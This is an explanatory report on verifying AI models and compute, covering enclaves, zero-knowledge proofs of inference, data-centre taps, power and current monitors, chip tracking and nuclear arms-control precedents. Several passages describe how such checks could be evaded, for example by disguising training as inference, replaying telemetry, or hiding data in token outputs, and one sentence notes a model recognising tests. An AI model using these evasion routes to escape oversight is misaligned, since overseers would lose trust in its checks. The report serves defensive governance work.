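The experiment ran Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. These enclaves had no AI chips, so the model ran on ordinary processors, and its weights had to be compressed to 4 bits each to fit in memory. The table compares the enclave results with those from the same number of processor cores outside an enclave, and from an Nvidia L40S chip running the uncompressed model.

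| | Enclave | Ordinary processors | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost of using an enclave at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors without one, and the cost of those processors at 21.7 times that of an AI chip without an enclave. The enclave therefore costs about 48 times as much as the chip (2.2 × 21.7). A test with 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours and cost about $11.60 in the enclave, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on the chip.

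Most of that delay comes from the lack of an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave that included one to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary run. Trask and colleagues cite a much lower figure from Nvidia, a loss of less than 5% of computing speed on an H100. At that rate, sealing the 17-minute test would add less than a minute. In a small audit, lawyers and engineers reviewing code will cost far more than the computing.

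Size is a bigger obstacle. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which alone would fill the memory of 25 H100s. The enclave then has to cover the connections between chips as well as the chips themselves. According to the 2024 trial's report, the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details of the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one chip, but by late 2026 it was far from Google's strongest model.

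### Who guards the machine

In 2025 researchers published physical attacks that defeated current enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues cite one of them. Software updates can fix some weaknesses, and a verifier can refuse an enclave that has not installed them. But someone who obtains a chip's secret keys can sign a false attestation that is indistinguishable from a real one. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of the field by the consultancy noze, points out that the H100's declared security guarantees do not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

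An enclave protects well against a curious administrator or a thief working over the internet, but poorly against a skilled attacker who has unsupervised physical access to the machine. A developer who hosts the machine might read the test questions or forge a passing result, and an evaluator who hosts it might copy the weights. Someone both sides trust therefore has to guard it.

In a commercial audit, a cloud company with no stake in the result could guard the machine, as Microsoft did in 2024. Google guarded the machine in its own pilot, which seems acceptable when a company would risk its reputation by cheating and gain only a set of test questions. A government testing a rival's military model could not rely on the rival's concern for its reputation, and would need something like the jointly guarded data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

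Using several makes of enclave only partly helps. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of three makes, independently. The chance of breaking all three, and so forging all three results, is

0.1^3 = 0.1%,

but the chance of breaking at least one, and so stealing what is inside, is

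1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 27%.

The result becomes 100 times as hard to forge, but the secrets become nearly three times as easy to steal. That trade-off may be good for a model whose weights are already public but very bad for a leading closed model.

### Proving an answer without showing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer can use any machine, because the evaluator checks the mathematics of the result. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which has four steps.

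1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights.
2. Software translates the model into arithmetic. The result is a very long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers, with equations that tie each number to the ones before it.
3. The developer runs the model on a question, and the software produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy all the equations and lead to the stated answer.
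4. The evaluator runs a short program on the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof. The program accepts or rejects the proof, and the evaluator learns nothing else about the weights.

It may seem odd that the last step can be short, since the evaluator has to be sure of billions of equations without going through them. The trick is to encode the equations as polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials of degree d can have the same value at no more than d points. Suppose an honest calculation and a false one give different polynomials of degree one million, and the verifier compares them at one point chosen at random from 2^61 possibilities. The chance that they happen to agree there is at most

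10^6 ÷ 2^61 ≈ 4 × 10^-13,

or less than one in two trillion. One comparison therefore does the work of checking every equation. In most systems nobody has to send the random point. Both sides compute it from the developer's commitments, so the developer cannot choose a convenient one. Random numbers mixed into the proof hide the weights, much as the unknown number of marbles already in Alice's buckets hid the contents of her bags.

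Translating the model into equations causes more problems than proving the result. AI models use fractions and functions such as exponentials, but the equations use whole numbers. Some systems approximate these functions, so their proofs apply to a slightly different model. *Sable* (2026) specifies every rounding step, so its proof covers one exact calculation.

### How large a model and how long a wait

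These proofs were recently far too slow for real models. zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The proof was 183 kilobytes, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best such methods as thousands of times slower than running the model, and infeasible for large models.

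In November 2026 Anthropic released a much faster system, FlashProve, as open source. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that it proved answers from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens per second on a single H100. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the cost at 70 to 95 times that of running the model without a proof.

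The task was easier than Maverick's 400 billion parameters suggest, because Maverick is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 17 billion. Among models that use all their parameters for every token, *Sable* proved Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion. *Seal, Then Sample* reached 70 billion, but only for a sample of the layers and in a single run. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system built around DeepSeek-V3, which is larger than Maverick.

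Checking only a sample of layers also requires a random choice that the developer can't influence. If the developer falsified one of 80 layers and the proof covered eight, the falsified layer would go unchecked nine times out of ten. If the developer could also redo the commitment until the draw missed that layer, it would avoid detection every time. A public source that releases random numbers after the developer has committed would prevent this. *Seal, Then Sample* tested such a source separately and left it out of its main measurements.

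*Sable* compares the systems by dividing the proving time by the number of active parameters and tokens. These figures make it possible to estimate how long a whole evaluation would take:

time = cost per parameter and token × active parameters × tokens.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and each question and its answer together come to 1,024 tokens, the length FlashProve was built for. The whole test is then 1,024,000 tokens.

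| System and model | Cost per parameter and token | Active parameters | Time for 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 13B | 30.2 picoseconds | 13 billion | 4.7 days |
| *Sable*, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 picoseconds | 32 billion | 4.4–6.8 hours |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 picoseconds | 17 billion | 2.7 hours |

Each row is for a single AI chip, but not the same chip, and *Sable* attributes part of its lead over zkLLM to newer hardware. *Sable* also doesn't yet hide the weights, so a developer could use it only for a model that is already public. Even so, a test that would have taken one chip most of a working week in 2024 now takes an afternoon, and a developer could divide the questions among several chips.

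These systems take less time per token to prove short conversations than long ones. As a conversation grows, the model has to compare each new token with more of the earlier ones, and this work is still small at 1,024 tokens. The tests that matter most for dangerous abilities often have an AI agent work for hours. If 1,000 such tasks used a million tokens each, FlashProve would need about 105 days on one chip at its published speed, and longer in practice because of the extra comparisons. A developer with a hundred chips to spare could still do it. But the proof would cover only what the model computed, not whether the practice computer the agent was attacking had responded as it should.

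There is less evidence on the size of the newest proofs and the time needed to check them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up that aims to prove whole replies from commercial services, replaces a design in which one component alone took up 150 megabytes. It pads each proof file to a fixed 8.4 megabytes so that the size reveals nothing about the reply. A laptop checked one proof in about a hundredth of a second, but that proof covered a small sample calculation, not a full model's reply.

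Published speeds deserve some caution. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reran one system on a model with 0.27 billion parameters and got 57 tokens a minute from an ordinary processor, a reassuring 89% of the published rate. But in August, noze found that outsiders could not rerun one vendor's claimed proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model, and that the vendor had not said which proof system it used. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic itself calls FlashProve "intermediate progress".

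Developers can get faster proofs by giving up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the developer commits to all the numbers in a run, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along one path through the network. The check takes 12 milliseconds. But each proof is about 3.4 megabytes, and roughly half of that is the model's weights and the codes that authenticate them, so 1,000 checks along non-overlapping paths could give the verifier more than a gigabyte of a 14-gigabyte model.

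### Enclave or proof

When the test questions are secret, the most important difference between an enclave and a zero-knowledge proof is that an enclave can hide the questions from the developer as well as the developer's weights from the evaluator. A zero-knowledge proof hides only the weights, because the developer has to run the model on the questions and therefore sees them.

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
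|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Under 5% on an H100, according to Nvidia | 70 to 95 times the ordinary cost with FlashProve |
| What both sides have to trust | The chip maker, the machine's guard and the software inside | The cryptography, the proving software and the translation into arithmetic |
| Does the developer see the questions? | No | Yes |
| Does the evaluator see the weights? | No | No |
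| What a successful attack could do | Steal the weights or questions, or forge the result | Forge the result |

An evaluator can reduce the problem by waiting for the developer's commitment before sending any questions. The developer then cannot retrain the model to suit the questions without breaking the commitment. But it can train its next model on them, so each set can be used only once. That is tolerable for a multiple-choice quiz, which is easy to replace, but a serious drawback for questions about nerve agents, which take experts a long time to write.

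The developer also has to prove that the answers were marked correctly. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) presents ways to prove a model's score for performance or fairness without disclosing its weights. This works well when a program can compare each answer with a key. If another AI model marks the answers, the developer has to prove that model's calculations too. If people mark them, as at AVERI, they have to read the answers, and no proof covers their judgement.

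Zero-knowledge proofs look most useful against model substitution, where the customer writes the question and has no reason to hide it from the company. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also considers an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that proving which version of a model is running was feasible and commercially useful, partly because developers want to detect tampering by their own staff. At 70 times the ordinary cost, a company would not prove every answer, but it could commit to all of them and prove a random sample that someone else picks. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add 7% to 10% to the cost of running the model.

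For a one-off safety test with secret questions, an enclave is the better choice today if the two sides can agree on a guard. They could also combine the methods, as South recommends for private AI systems in general. If the developer's proving software ran inside an enclave, the enclave would hide the questions. Someone who broke the enclave could steal them, but the proof would still prevent that person from faking a pass. Nobody has yet demonstrated this with a leading model.

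### A correct run of a poor test

Both technologies can confirm that the agreed test ran correctly on the agreed model, but not that the test was a good one. For example, a model that can recognise tests can still do so inside an enclave. A signature from a chip or a mathematical proof may give a poor test more authority than it deserves.

Schnabl and colleagues, in Attestable Audits, would let a developer audit a compressed copy of a model and treat the result as a valid approximation for the full model, with an attestation that the copy came from the full model. The result can mislead even when the attestation is true. In their prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9%. In a test of dangerous abilities, a gap like this would make the full model look safer than it is. If the developer had to stay below 55%, the compressed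 copy would pass and the model that customers used would fail.

The same prototype recorded toxic answers from the compressed model on 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%), compared with 13 for the uncompressed model. With so few cases, the compressed model's true rate could easily be between about 1% and 4%. The attestation proves that the count was 12, but it doesn't narrow that range.

A developer can also choose which correct result to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a leading company that tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best result. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above the average by luck. Running each test in a perfect enclave would not have prevented this. The remedy is a public log that records the start of every audit as well as its result, which would show that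 the other 26 tests took place.

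## Can instruments at a data centre show what it ran?

An enclave or a mathematical proof can confirm that an agreed model gave certain answers, but neither can show what nearby machines were doing. A company could pass every test with one model while running a second, untested one in the same building, and examining the first would not reveal the second. The deepest checks therefore examine the machines rather than the model. They are meant to establish that the inspected party's records account for all the computing its chips did, and that it has no other chips.

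### Records that never leave the building

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes how such monitoring might work from end to end. The design is for rival states. It assumes that the inspected party could be a government working with all of its country's companies, and that the verifier is an equally capable government trying to steal models and data.

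Both sides would rely on simple optical parts that they can inspect, so neither has to trust a chip that the other made. A fibre splitter, for example, is little more than strands of glass fused together to send the same light down two paths. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya thinks they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

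The system has five steps.

1. The inspected party divides its AI chips into groups of perhaps a few hundred, or more for training. Data can enter or leave a group only through monitored cables. Guards, cameras and sensors watch for other routes, such as radio signals.
2. On each cable, a device called a network tap copies the passing data and computes cryptographic commitments to it. The verifier receives only the commitments. A splitter shows the inspected party exactly what the tap sends out, so it can check that nothing else is leaving.
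3. The inspected party stores the data, with a list of which commitments belong to which prompts, answers or files.
4. Later, the verifier picks a random sample of commitments. The inspected party has to feed the matching data into a sealed room in the same building. The room holds at least three small clusters of computers: the inspected party trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last.
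5. Each cluster checks the data against the commitments, reruns the computation and screens the result for forbidden uses. A short verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If they find a violation, the verdict may do no more than identify the commitments to the suspicious data.

Confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. Unlike the jointly guarded data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, this arrangement needs no host country, but it does need a sealed room at every monitored site. The verifier's computers in that room handle model weights and customers' conversations, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. Those computers could leak one bit by deliberately reporting a disagreement, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on how many disagreements to tolerate.

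A mismatch could come from cheating, but also from a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If the verifier excuses every mismatch, a cheat can pass off violations as malfunctions, but if it treats every one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but does not specify one.

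A further, optional check would look for unused memory. The verifier would fill a machine's memory with random data, then request pieces of it under a tight deadline. A machine that returns them in time has no room left for a hidden model. Filling the working memory of a whole group would take tens of minutes, during which the chips could do nothing else. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

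Nobody has built this system yet, but the equipment is meant to cost less than 10% of the price of the machines it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that about 40 people at a workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on the general approach, which combines add-on devices outside the chips with a sealed cluster that releases very little. Demonstrations were still at an early stage, and the field was short of people and money. Mainland China, which any such treaty would need to include, had essentially no research community working on it.

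### Fingerprinting everything that goes in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) gives the most detailed design for the tap. The design would put a gateway device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway is meant to stop the inspected party from getting the results of hidden computing out, though it does not prevent the computing itself. A secret model is of little use if it can never leave the building or answer anyone outside.

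Commitments to the content of the traffic would miss messages hidden in its form, such as in the exact time each data packet leaves. The gateway therefore holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It also writes random numbers over the parts of each packet's header that a sender could choose freely. To keep either side from choosing these numbers, each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

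The commitments could reveal too much. AI services often send an answer one token at a time, and a model typically has about 200,000 possible tokens. If the gateway computed a separate code for each token, the verifier could work out the codes for all 200,000 in advance and look up each code as it arrived. The gateway can avoid this by computing each code from a longer stretch of data, such as ten tokens or 100 packets.

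The largest remaining gap is in the answers themselves. If reruns have to tolerate small rounding differences, a cheat might be able to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that would come to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

which is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the cheat controls all the answers. Exact reruns could nearly close the gap, so the gateway's value depends heavily on them.

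There is no hardware prototype and no measured cost. The researchers' Python simulation handled about 39 million bits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built devices that do parts of the job at that speed, and the researchers expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

Their main cost estimate is for storage. They calculate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out at most about 1.26 million terabytes a year. On 28-terabyte drives costing €500 each, storing it would cost

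(1,260,000 ÷ 28) × €500 = €22.5 million,

or less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. More efficient formats could reduce this greatly, but the figure leaves out the gateways, the sealed rooms and the guards. The drives would also hold a year of customers' conversations.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

Every operation on a chip uses some energy, and a meter on the power cable can measure the total without relying on the chip's own software. However, the energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's clock speed, all of which the inspected party controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could fit within this uncertainty. In simplified form,

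hidden operations ≤ (D × R + B) ÷ e,

where D is the number of declared operations, R is the range of energy that each might use, B is the uncertainty about the chip's background energy, and e is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

On an Nvidia A100 chip, declared operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The cheapest hidden operations used about 0.51. Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. The uncertainty about its energy then leaves room for hidden work equal to

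0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90

of the chip's capacity, and the uncertainty about background energy adds another 0.26. The total is 1.16, or 116%. It can exceed 100% because hidden work could use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. But 116% is also all the hidden work that would fit into the remaining 58% of the chip's time, so in this case the meter rules out nothing.

This calculation assumes every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible. When Kimpson and colleagues tried to hide work on a real chip without using more energy than an honest run, they hid work equal to between 19% and 41% of the chip's capacity. The most a cheat could hide is therefore between 41% and 116%.

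The verifier can lower the upper figure with more information or stronger assumptions. Each row of the table adds to the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter might miss, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| How much energy the declared work should use, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 34% |
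| Hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two realistic AI workloads | 7.1% |
| The chip had data loaded throughout, which narrows the range of its background energy | 5.9% |

The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and no usable method yet exists for checking it. If the verifier doesn't know the speed, rerunning the work leaves the figure at about 100%. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what a cheat would do. Even if 5.9% held across a cluster of 10,000 chips, the verifier could miss the work of 590 of them. Kimpson and colleagues tested individual A100s, using the chip's own energy counter instead of an outside meter, and give no figure for a whole data centre.

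### Recognising work by its current

Rapid changes in a chip's current are better evidence of what it ran than its total energy use is. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. A classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip regularly pauses to update the model's weights, which changes the current.

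The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned from only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the weight update raised the rate for the fourth disguise to at least 98%.

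A verifier could avoid installing coils by using the readings that chips report about themselves. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training this way with about 98% accuracy, though only 43% against the hardest disguise. But the inspected party's software supplies those readings, so a dishonest party could replay old readings from honest work. A coil is harder to fool, but the verifier needs physical access to install it and probably has to watch it continuously.

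*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reported a different approach, using a detector that did not need examples of training runs. It learned what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else. The declared work was a small language model, with 168 million parameters, reading prompts, writing answers or waiting idle on a single H200. Software scored each five-second stretch of current for how unusual it was, and an alarm began when three of five consecutive, overlapping stretches looked unusual.

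The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside work declared as inference. Excluding four that the recording cut short, the monitor caught all 188, with a median delay of three seconds, although an alarm was already sounding when 47 of them began.

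The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It raised none during the roughly 28 minutes of declared inference, but that period is so short that the true rate during inference could still be as high as six an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. Nobody has tested this method on several chips at once.

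The method also depends on the recording of honest work. If the recording leaves out something the chip normally does, the monitor usually reveals the gap by raising false alarms. Without idle time in the recording, for example, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A recording that contains training is more dangerous, because the monitor may then accept training as normal and raise no alarm. The verifier can run some known training to see whether the monitor reacts, but Kimpson found that a corrupted monitor could pass this test and still miss disguised training. Warhead inspectors have the same difficulty with their reference warhead.

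The recording also has to cover several days. In a rough check, a reference made from about four minutes of inference flagged 29% of the honest inference on other days.

Kimpson's result is consistent with the weak limits on total energy, because a cheat can match the total energy of an honest run and still produce a different pattern of current. The experiment shows that a monitor can notice undeclared work under laboratory conditions, but it does not show that a monitor can measure how much took place. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), also by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, looks for training in the power use of an entire data centre, which would need far fewer sensors. The method detected training hidden in declared inference, but only in simulated data.

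A current sensor can leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models. Their own classifier worked nearly as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements, so a verifier may be able to use a slower sensor that reveals less.

### What the readings say about behaviour

These instruments reveal almost nothing directly about how a model behaves. Measurements of the current will not show whether a model is helping a nurse or a poisoner. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary non-AI work set off the alarm as reliably as training did, and so did a run that discarded every update to the model, so an alarm does not prove that someone trained a model.

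What the instruments add is evidence that the declared records are complete. Suppose a clean sample of 300 suggests that fewer than 1% of a company's ten million recorded sessions break a rule. If the company left out another million sessions, and half of them broke the rule, the overall rate would be at least

500,000 ÷ 11,000,000 ≈ 4.5%,

and no sample of the records would show it. With a working tap, the verifier would sample from everything that crossed the cable and not from a list that the company had compiled. A current sensor could separately indicate that the chip was busy with something the records do not mention. Someone, or some software, would still have to read the sampled sessions to judge the model's behaviour.

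### Looking for undeclared data centres

Instruments cannot show what ran in a data centre that the verifier does not know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) divide the control of AI chips into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that have escaped it. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous systems come to need less computing, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings.

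The table shows how quickly the outward signs fade. The last column extends the estimate by Scher and colleagues that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 operations, the training limit in their draft treaty. This extension assumes that larger groups of chips work together without loss of efficiency.

| Size in H100s | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
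| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 4 months |

Satellite imaging is the least intrusive method, because it needs no permission and shows only the outside of a building. An image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures, but a hostile state can refuse them access to its airspace.

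Getting electricity records requires the power company's cooperation, and the records reveal more about ordinary customers. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, which distinguishes it from most offices but not from smelters, paper mills or the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. A 0.1-megawatt data centre uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those. Searching for data centres that small would mean examining the records of a great many innocent companies to find a few violators.

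These limits apply to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They base the threshold of 10,000 on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, a container of chips could break the draft treaty's training limit in four months without looking unusual from above, so a treaty with a limit that low has to stop chips from reaching such a container.

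### Following the chips

New advanced AI chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, only three firms produce the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, follow them through testing and packaging, and confirm that each arrives at a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient for new chips today. Governments could halt production if tracking failed, and nobody could yet build a secret factory for such advanced chips.

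Older chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. If those chips were comparable to H100s, they could fill 100 data centres of 10,000 each. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips.

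Tracking chips reveals who buys them, how many they buy and where they put them. Companies and armed forces may want to keep this secret, but it is far less sensitive than the data inside the machines because it includes no customers' conversations or model weights.

### Inspectors, warrants and researchers

Chip tracking cannot be perfect, and useful research may need very few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing to devise about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

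Scher lists 28 ways to help verify a ban on some AI research. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research without human experts who might reveal it.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be most effective against secret projects. Whistleblowing is among the least intrusive methods, since it does not require anyone to monitor people who have done nothing wrong. Searches of homes, offices and computers are much more intrusive. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve each search. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has used this power, so a right to inspect may be of little use if governments are reluctant to invoke it.

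Known AI companies could accept permanent auditors, much as every American nuclear power plant has had resident government inspectors since 1978. Software could also review the companies' code and report only suspected violations. Stricter measures would put monitoring software on researchers' work computers or make them work in secure rooms without their phones. These measures would reveal more about employees than any power meter would, and Scher warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

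Inspectors can also make small hidden sites less dangerous without finding them. A secret team might discover a better training method on a few chips but need a large cluster to exploit it. If inspectors monitor nearly all large clusters, they can review the training code there for unfamiliar methods. Scher considers this review especially valuable. Software could do much of the reading to protect trade secrets. The review reduces the danger only as long as new methods need a large cluster to become dangerous.

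## Do weak first checks grow into stronger ones?

Permanent auditors, short-notice searches and monitored research go far beyond the few weeks of testing that most AI companies have accepted so far. People who favour starting with imperfect checks expect each one to make it easier to introduce a stronger one. Nuclear arms control provides the longest record for testing this expectation. Between 1963 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union went from arguing over a few inspections to stationing inspectors outside each other's missile factories.

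### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could pick up underground explosions from abroad but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so someone would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year while the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about how the visits would work, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, so it required no inspections.

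Daley stresses that neither number came from an expert with a seismograph. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Some invented figures show why science could not settle the matter. Suppose there are 70 suspicious tremors a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors pick at random which ones to visit. With three visits, the chance of reaching at least one test is

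1 − (65 × 64 × 63) ÷ (70 × 69 × 68) ≈ 20%,

and with seven visits it is 42%. Now suppose that better seismometers rule out 50 of the earthquakes. Three visits then have a 60% chance and seven have 92%. Three visits with good seismometers would catch more than seven with poor ones, so progress in remote measurement can reduce the number of inspections a treaty needs.

The argument over a test ban continued despite this progress. A country can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how well this works depends on the rock and on whether anyone notices the digging. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to hide a test this way. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, expects the same over limits on AI training, because opponents can always describe another way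 to hide a training run.

The 1963 treaty did not lead quickly to anything stronger. Both countries went on testing underground for more than 25 years. The treaty may even have delayed a full ban, because moving the tests underground removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public.

### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, largely because American officials doubted that distant seismometers could measure Soviet tests accurately. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

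The governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other measure one nuclear explosion at its test site. The Americans preferred to use a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens shows how large the explosion was.

This was very intrusive, because foreign scientists worked for weeks at a secret site with instruments near a live nuclear weapon. But the question was narrow, the visits were reciprocal, and each side knew in advance what equipment the other would bring. A direct measurement also helped each country calibrate its seismometers at home, which improved later measurements from a distance.

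The two sides wrote the methods into a new protocol in 1990, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December. The protocol let the host fit devices to stop the measuring cables from picking up details of the bomb's design. The Soviet Union carried out its last test before the treaty took effect, and the United States stopped testing in 1992, so the stronger check remained in the treaty but there were few tests left to measure.

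### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Panda calls its verification "extremely intrusive". Inspectors counted the missiles at listed bases and watched the two countries destroy 2,692 of them. They could then make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, a limit that later fell to 15 and then 10. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one missile factory in the other's country for as long as 13 years.

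The Soviet Union had already taken a smaller step in 1986, when it accepted inspections of large military exercises on its territory under an agreement among 35 countries in Stockholm. That precedent helped, but Mikhail Gorbachev's desire to end an expensive confrontation mattered more. Banning the whole class of missiles also made checking easier, because finding a single one would prove a violation. Both sides limited inspectors to listed sites.

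The inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, relying on its own intelligence, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Later treaties on long-range weapons also included inspections, and the last of them, New START, allowed up to 18 a year. Those visits stopped when the pandemic began in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries to monitor each other from outside, as they had before the first American inspectors arrived nearly four decades earlier.

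### What Iraq changed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first designed its checks in Iraq for a country that kept honest records. Its inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, but they examined only what Iraq had declared. Other buildings there housed secret uranium enrichment work. The scale of the programme became known only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to search almost anywhere in the country.

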